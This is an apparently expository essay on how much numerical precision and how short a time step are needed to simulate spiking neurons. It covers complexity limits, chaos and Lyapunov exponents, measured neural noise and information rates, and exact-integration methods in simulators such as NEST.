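Neurons also receive signals from outside, and these signals need not satisfy any polynomial equation. In *Complexity Theory meets Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026), Fono, Wedlich and colleagues show that when such a signal drives a linear equation, the simplest kind, the signal can be easy to compute while the response is not. They call this complexity blowup. Boche and Pohl proved a similar result in 2021 for first-order equations, such as those describing a simple circuit of a resistor and a capacitor.

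Their version of the LIF neuron keeps the usual equation for the voltage V, but the current I that drives it is a synaptic current, which smooths the external input I_e:

τ_s dI/dt = −I + I_e

This equation has an exact solution:

I(t) = exp(−t/τ_s) × [ I(0) + (1/τ_s) ∫₀ᵗ exp(s/τ_s) I_e(s) ds ]

The solution for I contains an integral. If the input is I_e(s) = exp(−s/τ_s) f(s), where f is easy to compute, the exponentials inside the integral cancel and leave the integral of f. The other factors are easy to compute, so a polynomial-time method for computing I to many digits would also give one for the integral of f. Computing the voltage V is no easier, because the voltage equation gives I as a simple combination of V and its rate of change, and for smooth functions like these, a fast method for V yields a fast method for its rate of change.

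Harvey Friedman proved in 1984 that there is an f whose area is hard to compute. His proof relates areas to counting. A logical formula with m yes-or-no variables has 2ᵐ possible assignments. Deciding whether any of them makes the formula true is a typical NP problem, and counting how many do is a problem in #P (pronounced "sharp P"), the class of counting problems. Suppose an interval is divided into 2ᵐ slots, one for each assignment, and f is zero except for a small bump in every slot whose assignment makes the formula true. Computing f at any one point is easy because it takes a single check of the formula. But the total area is the number of bumps times the area of one bump, so computing it precisely enough means counting the assignments that make the formula true. Friedman's function covers all formulas at once.

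Fono and colleagues conclude that some easily computed input gives the LIF neuron an output that no program can compute in polynomial time, provided that FP ≠ #P, meaning that some counting problems cannot be solved in polynomial time. Nobody has proved this condition, although it would follow from P ≠ NP. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs of a related algebraic statement, VP ≠ VNP. It implies that computing the permanent of a matrix, a sum with exponentially many terms, takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. The proofs do not settle whether FP ≠ #P, because a program can also work on the individual bits of numbers.

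The theorem also shows that solving a linear equation with easy inputs is never harder than #P. Such equations are therefore easier than the PSPACE-hard cases that Kawamura found, unless #P and PSPACE are equally hard.

The practical effect may be small, as Fono and colleagues emphasise. Their result concerns the worst case and doesn't produce an explicit input. The difficulty may also appear only at high accuracy, as the bumps suggest. For f to stay smooth however large m is, the bumps' height must shrink faster than any power of their width, for example as 2 to the power of −m². Separating one count from the next then takes roughly m² + m binary digits, so 53 digits allow only six variables, and a computer can quickly check all 64 assignments. Bumps as tall as they are wide would need only about 2m digits, so 53 digits would cover 26 variables, but if the interval lasts one second, an input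 with that many variables would have a separate feature every 15 nanoseconds.

The part of the solution that is hard to compute may also come after the neuron's first spike. The equations describe the voltage only until it reaches the threshold, so what the solution does later doesn't affect the time of that spike. And networks of LIF neurons usually receive trains of brief spikes instead of arbitrary smooth signals. The integral then becomes a sum with one decaying exponential for each spike, which is easy to compute if the spike times are. The theorem therefore gives little reason to doubt a claim that a LIF simulation is accurate to 20 digits. It does rule out, if FP ≠ #P, a general simulator that accepts every easily computed input and whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of digits.

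### The cost of chaos

Longer runs are also harder to simulate precisely, because a small early error has more time to grow. The Lyapunov exponent λ measures the average rate of this growth. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (Clark, 2026) defines a set of exponents, one for each independent direction in which two runs can differ. Almost any small difference has a component in the fastest-growing direction, so the largest exponent soon dominates the growth. If that exponent is positive, nearby runs separate exponentially and the system is chaotic.

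Suppose the copy starts with an error δ. While the error is still small, after a time T it has grown to about δ × exp(λT). To keep it below the tolerance e, the copy needs δ ≤ e × exp(−λT). Taking logarithms gives the number of binary digits:

digits ≈ log₂(1/e) + λT/ln 2

The first term is the precision the user wants at the end, and the second is the extra precision needed because chaos amplifies errors along the way. If λ is 10 per second, an illustrative value, the second term is 14.4 binary digits for every second of activity. An FP32 rounding error, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ relative to the size of the signal, then grows to the size of the signal itself in about 1.7 seconds. An FP64 error takes about 3.7 seconds. Doubling the length of the numbers therefore adds only two seconds, and simulating one hour would require about 52,000 binary digits.

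These figures include only the initial rounding error, but the machine rounds again at every step. With steps of 0.1 ms and λ = 10, the later errors could total as much as 1,000 times the first if they all pointed in the same direction. Offsetting them would take another 10 binary digits; without those digits, the simulation would stay accurate for 0.7 seconds less. In practice, errors partly cancel, so the loss is usually smaller.

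The number of digits grows only in proportion to the duration, but the number of time steps can grow much faster. With Euler's method the error is proportional to the step, so at λ = 10 each additional second requires steps about 22,000 times shorter. A fourth-order method, whose error shrinks with the fourth power of the step, needs steps about 12 times shorter for each additional second. With any method of fixed order, the number of steps therefore grows exponentially with the duration. Programs can avoid this by using more terms of a series as the required precision rises, or by solving the equations exactly between spikes, as is possible for LIF neurons.

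The formula gives the digits needed for each variable. The total rate at which a chaotic system loses information about its starting state is the sum of its positive exponents, called the entropy rate. Dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits per second, as *Structured chaos shapes spike-response noise entropy in balanced neural networks* (2013) does. In *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, Monteforte and Wolf (2010) computed this rate for networks of theta neurons, a model that includes the gradual upswing of voltage into a spike. The networks were balanced, meaning that strong excitatory and inhibitory inputs nearly cancelled, which produces irregular firing like that of the cortex. They lost on the order of one bit per spike per neuron, or roughly 2,000 bits per second for 2,000 neurons firing once a second.

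### Lyapunov exponents of spiking networks

A network can fire irregularly without being chaotic. In *Reservoirs of Stability*, Monteforte and Wolf (2011) studied balanced networks of inhibitory LIF neurons and found that all the exponents were negative except the zero exponent for a shift in time. With many connections per neuron, the exponents approached −1/τ, or −100 per second for a time constant of 10 ms. Tiny errors therefore died out about as fast as in an isolated neuron. For such a network, the second term of the formula disappears, and a longer run needs few extra digits.

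Larger errors, however, grew quickly. When Monteforte and Wolf removed a single spike, the perturbed run separated exponentially from the original, at a rate of about 0.9 times the number of connections per neuron times the firing rate. With 1,000 connections per neuron and 10 spikes per second, that rate is 9,000 per second, so the difference grew by a factor of e (2.718) about every 0.1 ms. Clark uses the established name "stable chaos" for this combination of irregular activity, stability to tiny errors and instability to larger ones.

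Monteforte and Wolf picture each run as lying inside a narrow tube. Errors smaller than the tube's radius shrink, and errors that cross into a neighbouring tube grow exponentially. The radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of neurons, so a network 100 times larger has tubes ten times narrower and needs about 3.3 more binary digits. Because the tubes are not perfectly uniform, the chance that an error of size ε leads to separation is 1 − exp(−ε/ε₀), where ε₀ is the typical radius. Even a very small error therefore has a small chance of making the simulation diverge, and this risk recurs many times in a long simulation. If the chances were independent, the number of digits required would grow with the logarithm of the duration, which is still far slower than in a chaotic network.

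Gu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *The Dynamics of Balanced Spiking Neuronal Networks Under Poisson Drive*, extended the stability result to networks with both excitatory and inhibitory neurons. They proved that the largest exponent is negative for integrate-and-fire networks in which every incoming spike changes the voltage instantly, whatever the timing of the external spikes. Two nearby runs generally become identical after a finite time, partly because neurons reset when they fire. If the same spike pushes a neuron over the threshold in both runs, the neuron restarts from the same voltage in both, which removes the difference in its voltage.

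The theta and LIF neurons give opposite results because they start spikes differently. Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, built a neuron model with an adjustable sharpness of spike onset. As they made the onset sharper, the largest exponent rose roughly in proportion, peaked, and then fell to zero, where the network became stable. A sharper onset makes a neuron more unstable near its threshold but shortens the time it spends there. Beyond the peak, few input spikes arrive during that time, and chaos comes in short bursts that involve only a few neurons. The exponent also rose and then fell in a model of a cortical column with 77,169 neurons and about 285 million synapses. Larger networks needed a sharper onset to become stable, and networks with strong enough excitation stayed chaotic however sharp the onset was.

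Firing rates and the irregularity of spike trains hardly changed throughout, so a modeller can't infer from matching firing statistics how many digits a single run requires, or even whether the original is chaotic. Both depend on the Lyapunov exponent, which has to be worked out from the mechanism of the spike.

### When the averages survive

A simulation of a chaotic system may lose the original's spike times and still have the right averages. This is likely when the system settles into one typical long-run pattern of activity from almost any starting state, and small numerical errors change that pattern only slightly. For example, *Mechanisms underlying a thalamocortical transformation during active tactile sensation* used a time step of 0.05 ms to simulate circuits that process touch from whiskers. With smaller steps, the firing rates and the degree of synchrony stayed similar, while individual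 voltage traces drifted apart over long runs. *Design Fast Algorithms For Hodgkin-Huxley Neuronal Networks* (Tian and Zhou, 2021) used steps about ten times longer than usual for networks of Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, which model the ion channels that produce a spike, and still reproduced the mean firing rate and the largest Lyapunov exponent.

Dou and colleagues prove part of this for feedforward LIF networks. Under several assumptions about firing rates and the distribution of voltages, the error in smooth averages over a fixed duration is proportional to the time step. Their extension to recurrent networks requires stronger assumptions.

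Long time steps can also change the averages themselves. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) reports that longer steps sharply raised the entropy rate in networks whose units have smooth firing rates instead of spikes. Clark's equations for such a network suggest why. At each step, a unit keeps a fraction 1 − h of its old value and adds new input, where h is the step length divided by the unit's time constant. When h reaches 1, the unit keeps none of its old value, so the simulation no longer describes a unit with memory.

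Averages can also fail if a network has two stable patterns of activity. A tiny early error may make the copy settle into the other pattern, and its firing rates will then differ from the original's for the rest of the run. Learning rules that depend on firing order can have the same effect, because each error in the order changes the synapses, which changes later activity.

### Trained networks of fixed depth

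A trained network has no time step and a fixed number of layers, which makes the cost of extra digits much easier to bound. Suppose that layer k multiplies its input by a matrix and applies ReLU. Let E_k be the largest error in any activation after that layer, and let A_k be the largest sum of absolute values along a row of the matrix. The matrix can magnify an existing error by at most A_k, and ReLU never increases it. The layer also adds a new rounding error r_k, so

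E_k ≤ A_k E_{k−1} + r_k

Each rounding error therefore passes through all the later layers, and may grow in each of them. If a row has m entries, the activations are no larger than X and the unit roundoff is u, then r_k is at most about m u A_k X. When no A_k exceeds some number A of at least 2, adding up the contributions from L layers gives

E_L ≤ 2 m u X Aᴸ

To bring the final error below e, the machine needs about log₂(1/e) + L log₂ A + log₂(2mX) binary digits. For L = 32 layers with A = 2, rows of m = 4,096 entries and activations no larger than X = 1, the last two terms add up to 45 digits, so a final error of 0.001 requires about 55, slightly more than FP64 has. Matrices in real networks may have much larger row sums, which would require more digits. But the bound is very pessimistic, because it assumes that all rounding errors point in the worst direction and that every layer magnifies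 them as much as it can.

The 45 extra digits and the number of additions and multiplications depend on the network, not on the precision requested. Multiplying two d-digit numbers by the school method takes about d² single-digit operations, so raising the output precision from 10 digits to 1,000 lengthens the numbers from 55 digits to 1,045 and multiplies the computing time by about 360. With Euler's method, the same improvement would multiply the number of steps by 2 to the power of 990. In networks that use softmax, computing time still grows polynomially with precision because, as Fono and colleagues note, programs can compute the exponentials in polynomial time. Attention multiplies activations by one another, so how much it magnifies errors depends on the size of the activations, which has a maximum for a given network and a limited length of text.

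A recurrent network amounts to a deep network with one layer for each time step, so the term L log₂ A grows with the duration, just as λT/ln 2 does in the formula for chaos. However, A is the largest possible magnification in one step, whereas the Lyapunov exponent λ reflects the average magnification that occurs.

A language model writing a long text falls between these cases. The activations for each new token depend on the earlier tokens through the same fixed number of layers, so rounding errors don't build up from token to token as long as the copy and the original have produced the same text. But if rounding changes one token, the two models have different inputs from then on, and the bound no longer applies to the difference between them.

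## How precise the brain's own signals are: measurements of noise, sampling rate and information

The formulas for computing time leave open the tolerance e and the length of the time step. Both should depend on the signals being simulated. If a neuron's voltage fluctuates randomly by a millivolt, computing it to a billionth of a millivolt has little use, and a simulation can update a slow signal less often than a fast one. Physiologists have measured how fast and how noisy neural signals are, mostly in rats, mice and flies, and often in only a few cells.

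### How often a signal has to be read

Any signal is a sum of sine waves of different frequencies. By the sampling theorem, if a signal contains only frequencies below B hertz (cycles per second), readings taken 2B times a second determine all of it, including the stretches between readings. If x(n/2B) is the nth reading, the formula is

x(t) = Σₙ x(n/2B) × sinc(2Bt − n), where sinc(z) = sin(πz)/(πz)

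Each sinc curve equals 1 at its own reading and 0 at all the others, so the sum passes through every reading. It is the only signal containing only frequencies below B hertz that does so.

Signals too fast for the sampling rate look like slower ones in the readings, an error called aliasing. A 900 Hz wave completes nine-tenths of a cycle between readings taken 1,000 times a second. Moving nine-tenths of a cycle forwards looks the same as moving one-tenth backwards, so the readings match those of a 100 Hz wave. No later processing can undo this error, so engineers filter out high frequencies before taking readings. Malyshev, Tchumatchenko and colleagues (2013), in *Energy-efficient encoding by shifting spikes in neocortical neurons*, filtered their recordings of rat neurons at 10,000 Hz and then took 20,000 readings a second.

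Real neural signals meet the theorem's condition only approximately. A signal that starts and stops has some content at every frequency, spikes have steep edges, and filters weaken high frequencies gradually instead of cutting them off. In practice, B is the frequency above which the remaining signal is too small to distinguish from noise.

Mansour, Takalo and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic high-frequency jumping synchronises vision to high-speed behaviour*, measured the highest frequency at which signals exceed noise in the eyes of living houseflies. A fly's light-sensitive cells, the photoreceptors, pass graded signals to large monopolar cells (LMCs). In response to bursts of light like those a fly sees when it turns quickly, the photoreceptors' signal exceeded the noise up to about 440 Hz, and the LMCs' signal up to about 1,000 Hz. Capturing the LMCs' signal would therefore take about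 2,000 samples a second. A simulation with a time step of 1 ms can represent only frequencies below 500 Hz, so it would miss the upper half of the LMCs' range. With low-contrast random flicker, the traditional test stimulus, the limit for LMCs was only about 255 Hz, so a modeller who relied on that test would have judged 1 ms short enough.

Calcium imaging is often too slow to check a copy's spike times. It follows neural activity through the light from a calcium-sensitive marker, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that it often takes only 1 to 30 readings a second. Even 30 readings a second can't capture anything faster than 15 Hz, so such recordings can test only the slower changes in a copy's activity.

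The sampling theorem gives the rate needed to store a signal. Computing the signal in a simulation usually requires shorter time steps than the theorem suggests, because the simulation's error also depends on step length.

### How much information a noisy signal carries

Noise limits how many different messages a signal can convey. Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

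where C is in bits per second, S is the variance of the signal and N is the variance of the noise. The formula assumes noise with a bell-shaped distribution that is equally strong at all frequencies up to B. With B = 1,000 Hz and S/N = 15, the capacity is 1,000 × log₂ 16 = 4,000 bits per second, or 2 bits for each of the 2,000 readings. When the ratio differs between frequencies, one adds up log₂(1 + S/N) across the band.

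A copy would still need more than 2 bits to store each reading, because 2 bits distinguish only four levels and rounding to four levels would add a large error of its own. If the levels are evenly spaced and rounding may add at most 1 per cent to the variance of the noise, the copy needs about 92 levels, or 7 bits, to cover the range of this signal. Rounding this finely lowers the capacity by only about 14 bits per second.

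To estimate a cell's information rate, researchers usually present the same stimulus many times, then treat the average response as the signal and deviations from it as noise. In 1996 Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and Simon Laughlin applied information theory to the graded synapses of the blowfly's eye and found that large monopolar cells (LMCs) carry information three to five times faster than axons that use spikes. A later review put the rate for the connection between one photoreceptor and an LMC at about 1,250 bits per second. The blowfly's photoreceptors transmit about 1,000 bits per second in daylight, compared with just over 200 in the much smaller fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, according to *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*.

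Mansour and colleagues revised these figures upwards. Housefly photoreceptors peaked at 1,200 to 2,500 bits per second and LMCs at 2,500 to 4,100, although the highest values came from a single male. They attribute much of the increase to the stimulus. A photoreceptor has tens of thousands of tiny units that catch photons, and each unit needs time to recover after a catch. Dark gaps between bursts of light allow recovery, whereas continuous random flicker leaves many units still recovering. In the same kinds of cell, random flicker gave rates two to three times lower. An information rate therefore depends on the class of inputs as well as the cell, as a stated precision does.

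Much of this information is lost when a cell turns a graded signal into spikes. In a spider's touch receptor, *The efficiency of sensory information coding by mechanoreceptor neurons* (1997) found a capacity of more than 2,000 bits per second in the voltage, but only about 200 in the spikes. In mammals, *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses* measured a mean of 20.6 bits per second in ten cells that relay signals from the retina. *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains* (Strong, Koberle and colleagues, 1996) estimated the information in the spikes of a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly by measuring how much the spike patterns varied over a long changing stimulus, then subtracting the variation that remained when the same stimulus was repeated. This method needs no assumption about which features of the spike train matter.

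### How precisely neurons time their spikes

*Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons* (Mainen and Sejnowski, 1995) tested how consistently a single neuron responds to the same input. The experiments used slices of rat cortex, with drugs blocking the synapses to minimize interference from other cells, and injected current into the cell body through an electrode. Under a constant current lasting 0.9 seconds, the number of spikes varied little between trials, but the standard deviation of their timing grew from 0.6 ms for the first spike to 31 ms for the last, because small variations in the intervals between spikes added up. A dozen independent intervals, each with a standard deviation of 9 ms, would produce about the same spread.

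They then used a current that fluctuated like the combined input from many synapses, and repeated exactly the same fluctuations on each trial. At their most reliable, all ten cells fired nearly all their spikes at the same times on every trial, with a standard deviation below 1 ms. Slower fluctuations made the timing less precise.

How precisely a neuron times its spikes depends largely on how fast its voltage is rising when it reaches the threshold. The timing error is roughly the voltage noise divided by the rate of rise. With noise of 0.2 mV, the error is about 0.1 ms if the voltage climbs at 2 mV per ms, and about 10 ms if it climbs at 0.02 mV per ms. Slow crossings also cause a simulation's worst timing errors, so strongly fluctuating input, which makes the voltage rise faster at the threshold, makes spike times more accurate in both the neuron and its simulation.

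Part of the noise comes from ion channels, protein pores in the membrane that open and close at random. *Accurate and Fast Simulation of Channel Noise in Conductance-Based Model Neurons* reproduced the difference in spike reliability between constant and fluctuating current in a model neuron whose only noise came from its channels. Tracking individual channels gave nearly the same reliability as replacing them with a random term of the right size, so a simulation doesn't have to track each channel to reproduce this reliability closely. Channel noise matters more in thin fibres, where a few channels carry the signal. Simulations suggest that in axons thinner than about 0.1 micrometres, random channel openings would trigger so many false spikes that the axon would be useless for communication.

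Even fluctuating input doesn't always produce precise spikes. In Mainen and Sejnowski's recordings, spikes occasionally appeared, vanished or jumped by tens of milliseconds from one trial to the next. *Multiple Spike Time Patterns Occur at Bifurcation Points of Membrane Potential Dynamics* explored this by gradually changing the size of the fluctuations. Spike times stayed stable over wide ranges of fluctuation size, but at particular sizes a small change in the input shifted them a lot, and the neuron switched between several patterns. Near such a point, a useful simulation should produce each pattern about as often as the neuron does, because no single pattern is correct.

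### How reliable synapses are

Mainen and Sejnowski deliberately left out synapses, which are much less dependable. A spike that arrives at a synapse often releases no transmitter at all. If each spike succeeds with probability p, the number of releases from n spikes has a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of

CV = √((1 − p)/(np))

For one spike and p = 0.1, this is 3, so the typical variation is three times the average effect.

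*The Effect of Neural Noise on Spike Time Precision* compared the sources of noise in a detailed model of a hippocampal neuron. Random release of transmitter blurred spike times by about 2.5 ms on average. Variation in the effect of each packet of transmitter added 0.03 to 0.6 ms, depending on the type of synapse, and ion channels added 0.02 to 0.15 ms. All the sources together blurred spike times by about 3 ms, ranging from 0.2 ms when the voltage rose steeply to 10 ms when it changed very slowly. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that Mainen and Sejnowski's value of under 1 ms is close to a best case for neurons that receive their input through synapses.

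The lasting strength of a synapse is far more precise than a single release. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) estimated this precision from electron microscope images of rat hippocampus. Many synapses sit on small swellings called spines, whose size is a good indicator of the synapse's strength. Occasionally one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both have experienced the same spikes on both sides, so any difference between them reflects imprecision in the process that sets their strength. Across 17 such pairs, the median CV of the spines' volumes was 0.083. When the two spines were on different dendrites, it was 0.39.

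Spine volumes ranged over a factor of 60. Bartol and colleagues counted how many sizes fit into that range if an ideal observer is to assign a spine to the right one of two neighbouring sizes 69 per cent of the time:

number of sizes = log(60) / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

One laboratory estimated that a synapse can store 4.7 bits. *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, a later paper by Samavat, Bartol and colleagues at the same laboratory, used a different method. The Salk Institute (2024) reports that this method gave 24 categories of synaptic strength and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits. The capacity can also change. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* found that it increased in another part of the rat hippocampus after intense stimulation caused a lasting strengthening of synapses.

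The rounding error in BF16 is at most 0.4 per cent, about a twentieth of the variation that Bartol and colleagues found, so storing the strength of a single synapse requires little precision. They also worked out how synapses with unreliable release could have such well-matched sizes if they average over many spikes. By the formula above, a synapse with p = 0.1 must average over about 1,300 spikes to bring the CV down to 0.083, which takes 22 minutes at one spike per second. With p = 0.5 it needs about 145 spikes, or two and a half minutes.

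### What one extra spike does in living cortex

Measurements on single cells do not show whether a network damps or amplifies a small disturbance. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010), London, Roth and colleagues recorded from neurons in living rats' barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. They estimated that one extra spike in a neuron leads to about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. If a neuron has 1,000 targets, this requires only a 2.8 per cent chance of an extra spike in each. They calculated that such amplification produces random voltage variations of 2.2 to 4.5 mV that carry no information about the stimulus. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates, since this noise would disrupt precise spike patterns.

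Malyshev and colleagues tested whether sensitivity must produce so much noise. In slices of rat visual cortex, they injected each fluctuating current into a neuron twice, once with a small added pulse that mimicked the effect of one incoming spike and once without it. Over 12,105 repetitions, the neurons fired 1,146 extra spikes in the 35 ms after the pulse. But the total rose by only 781, because the neurons fired less over the next 65 ms. About a third of the extra spikes would have occurred anyway but came earlier. At a lower background firing rate, the share was 22 per cent.

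This weakens the case for runaway noise, but spikes are still amplified. If a third of London and colleagues' 28 spikes were also shifted, about 19 would still be new. A shifted spike is also an error in a simulation meant to reproduce a single run. Inhibition may matter more. ECN Berlin, a neuroscience centre, describes recordings by James Poulet's group in which one spike from an excitatory cell had no effect on neighbouring excitatory cells but made an inhibitory cell fire, and that cell then silenced others. A spike's effect therefore depends on which cells receive it, and the figure of 28 is an estimate for only one area of cortex.

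### Whether a copy need only be finer than the noise

These measurements support the common argument that a simulation needs only modest precision. If a neuron's voltage has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 mV, two runs of the same neuron on the same input will typically differ by about 1.4 mV. A copy with an extra error of 0.1 mV would differ from the neuron only slightly more than two runs of the neuron differ from each other. Because this error is below the noise floor, reducing it further would gain very little.

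If a copy stores a voltage between −90 and +10 mV in 8 bits, its 256 levels are 0.39 mV apart, and the rounding error is at most half of that in either direction. If all such errors are equally likely, their standard deviation is 0.39/√12, or about 0.11 mV, which gives a variance of about 0.013 mV². Variances of independent errors add, so rounding increases the variance of noise with a standard deviation of 1 mV by about 1.3 per cent. An experimenter would need roughly 50,000 independent readings to detect this increase. For the 2.2 to 4.5 mV noise given by London and colleagues, the increase is below 0.3 per cent.

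In a chaotic network, extra digits of precision keep a digital copy close to a single run of the original for only a little longer, and by then the network's own noise would have made two runs of the original diverge too. The theorem that noisy analogue networks can compute no more than a finite automaton can also suggests that unlimited digits aren't needed.

However, the argument requires a small weak error, not a small strong error, so the simulation has to include noise of the right size. For example, suppose a constant drive would bring a LIF neuron to 19 mV above rest, and its threshold is 20 mV above rest. Noise of 1 mV will push the neuron over the threshold from time to time, but a simulation without noise will never spike, even if it is perfectly accurate otherwise.

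The noise floor also depends on the quantity measured. The random noise in 10,000 independent cells largely cancels in their average, which varies by only 0.01 mV if each cell varies by 1 mV. Independent rounding errors would cancel equally well, but an error shared by all the cells would not. In the 8-bit format above, a threshold of −45 mV falls between two levels and is stored as −45.08 mV. This error is a thirteenth of one cell's noise but eight times the noise in the average, and it makes every neuron in the network fire slightly too easily.

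Averaging over time also lowers the noise floor. When the probability of release is 0.1, the standard deviation of a single release is 300 per cent of the mean, while the spine sizes that Bartol and colleagues measured agree to about 8 per cent. In the fly's eye, the combined signal of tens of thousands of photon-catching units has a signal-to-noise ratio of up to about 2,000 in its clearest frequency range. If a voltage with a standard deviation of 10 mV had that ratio at every frequency, its noise would be 0.22 mV, and 8-bit rounding would add 25 per cent to the noise variance instead of 1.3 per cent.

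A network's output can be much less sensitive to noise than its spikes are. In the model network of *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network*, very weak injected noise shifted the spike times but hardly affected how accurately the population represented an angle. Noise 30 times stronger changed the whole pattern of activity but increased the error only modestly. This supports the noise-floor argument for random errors, but the experiment didn't test errors that push all the neurons the same way.

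Rounding often produces errors of that kind, because it responds to the same value in the same way every time. Suppose a simulation with a time constant of 10 ms and steps of 0.1 ms rounds the voltage to 8 bits after every step. Without input, a neuron 15 mV above rest should move 1 per cent of the way back, or 0.15 mV, in the first step. This is less than half the gap between levels, so rounding returns the voltage to its previous value. A real neuron would be within about 0.1 mV of rest after 50 ms, but the simulated neuron stays 15 mV above rest indefinitely. Likewise, if a learning rule strengthens a synapse stored in BF16 by 0.1 per cent at a time, every increase is lost to rounding.

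Adding noise at each step keeps the voltage from getting stuck, because the noise sometimes moves it to the next level. Rounding errors still accumulate over the 100 steps in each time constant. For noise that should have a standard deviation of 1 mV, the simulated variance is about 50 per cent too high. The 1.3 per cent figure applies only when the machine rounds a finished signal once. A simulation can avoid most of the problem by calculating in FP32 and rounding only the values it saves.

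Some of what looks like noise may also be a response to something nobody recorded. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, tracked the whiskers of mice that were feeling for objects. More than 70 per cent of the spikes fell in brief periods just after a whisker touched something. The number of spikes per touch varied less than it would in a Poisson process, the usual model of random firing, and often as little as is mathematically possible. A neuron can fire only a whole number of spikes, so if it averages 0.5 per touch, the variance can't be below 0.25, whereas a Poisson process would give 0.5. Without tracking the touches, an experimenter would have attributed much of the variation in these spike trains to noise.

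Variation can also come from the state of the surrounding network. *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* found that when living animals were touched repeatedly, their neurons' spike times shifted together from trial to trial. Treating each neuron's shift as separate noise would lose this shared structure. *Spike reliability is cell type specific and shapes excitation and inhibition* (Russo, Stanley and Najafi, 2025) reports that reliability depends on cell type, so the noise floor may too.

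A simulation that replaced a mouse's touch signals with random numbers could match the mean and variance of its spike counts and still fail to respond when a whisker touched an object. Estimates of the noise floor are therefore most reliable when the experimenter controls or records the input, so that responses to it aren't counted as noise. In such experiments, the noise floor for cortical spike times is about a millisecond under strongly fluctuating input, far below the tens of milliseconds of variation seen under constant current.

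## How time steps and rounding change simulated spiking networks: numerical experiments

When a simulation disagrees with a recording from living tissue, it is hard to tell how much of the mismatch comes from the computer's arithmetic and how much from the neuron's noise or a wrong model. If the simulation is meant to reproduce a set of equations instead, only the arithmetic can cause an error, and researchers can measure that error against a formula or a second simulation with much shorter time steps.

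### One step of a simulator

Most simulators of large spiking networks are time-driven, meaning they advance all the neurons together in steps of fixed length. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) divides each step into four stages. Each processor core advances its own neurons' voltages by one step and records which neurons have reached the threshold. The cores then pack those neurons' ID numbers into short lists and send the lists to the cores that store the outgoing synapses. These cores look up each synapse and add its strength to the input of the receiving neuron.

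Each synapse delays its input, because signals in the brain take time to travel. The program keeps a ring of slots for each neuron's future input, one slot per step. With steps of 0.1 ms, the input from a spike with a delay of 1.5 ms goes 15 slots ahead. As long as no delay is shorter than a step, the cores can work independently until the step ends.

An event-driven simulator works out whether a neuron will next receive or fire a spike and jumps straight to that moment, so it has no fixed time step. This saves work when spikes are rare, but neurons in the cortex receive them often. In the network that Schöfmann and colleagues simulate, a neuron has 3,880 incoming synapses on average, each delivering about 3.2 spikes per second. The neuron therefore receives about 12,400 spikes per second, or more than one every 0.1 ms, so an event-driven program would update it more often than a time-driven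 program with a 0.1 ms step.

The advantage of event-driven simulation is precision. On a grid of 1 ms, spikes at 2.1 ms and 2.7 ms both count as spikes at 3 ms, and their order is lost. Morrill, Pehle and Zador (2026), in *Bullet Trains*, keep the exact times. Their program checks the voltage at the start and end of each interval between incoming spikes, and at its peak in between. If the voltage crosses the threshold, a numerical search finds the crossing time to the last digit the machine can store. To save time, the program processes a batch of incoming spikes in parallel, discards everything it calculated after the neuron's first output spike, and resumes from there. This made it up to 44 times faster than processing the spikes one by one.

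### Exact integration and the time of a spike

Time-driven programs can also avoid much of the error of Euler's method. Between spikes the LIF equation is linear, so its solution is known. Rotter and Diesmann (1999), in *Exact digital simulation of time-invariant linear systems with applications to neuronal modeling*, turned such solutions into an update rule called exact integration. For a drive D that stays constant during a step of length h, and a voltage u measured from rest, the rule is

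u(next) = D + (u − D) × exp(−h/τ)

The program calculates the exponential once and reuses it, so a step costs about as much as a step of Euler's method. The rule also works with a synaptic current I that decays with its own time constant τ_s. If I is in the same units as the voltage, then

u(next) = a u + b I and I(next) = c I

where a = exp(−h/τ), c = exp(−h/τ_s) and b = τ_s (a − c)/(τ − τ_s). In a comparison with general-purpose solvers on integrate-and-fire neurons, Rotter and Diesmann found that exact integration consistently gave the smallest errors, both in the voltage and in the spike times. It requires linear equations with fixed coefficients. Passive dendrites qualify, but Hodgkin-Huxley neurons don't, because their conductances change with the voltage. The shape of each synaptic input must itself solve an equation of this kind, as NEST's *Integrating neural models using exact integration*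 explains in the documentation of NEST, a widely used simulator.

Exact integration gives the right voltage at each grid point, but the program still records the spike at the end of the step in which it occurs. *Exact subthreshold integration with continuous spike times* (Morrison, Straube and colleagues, 2007) combined exact integration with interpolation, which estimates when the voltage crossed the threshold from its values before and after the crossing.

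A LIF neuron with a time constant of 20 ms and a threshold 15 mV above rest illustrates the gain from each method. Starting from rest under a steady drive of D mV, it spikes after 20 × ln(D/(D − 15)) ms.

| Method | Spike time at D = 20 mV (ms) | Spike time at D = 15.1 mV (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 27.73 | 100.35 |
| Euler, 1 ms steps | 28 | 98 |
| Euler, 0.1 ms steps | 27.7 | 100.1 |
| Exact integration, 1 ms steps | 28 | 101 |
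| Exact integration with linear interpolation, 1 ms steps | 27.73 | 100.35 |

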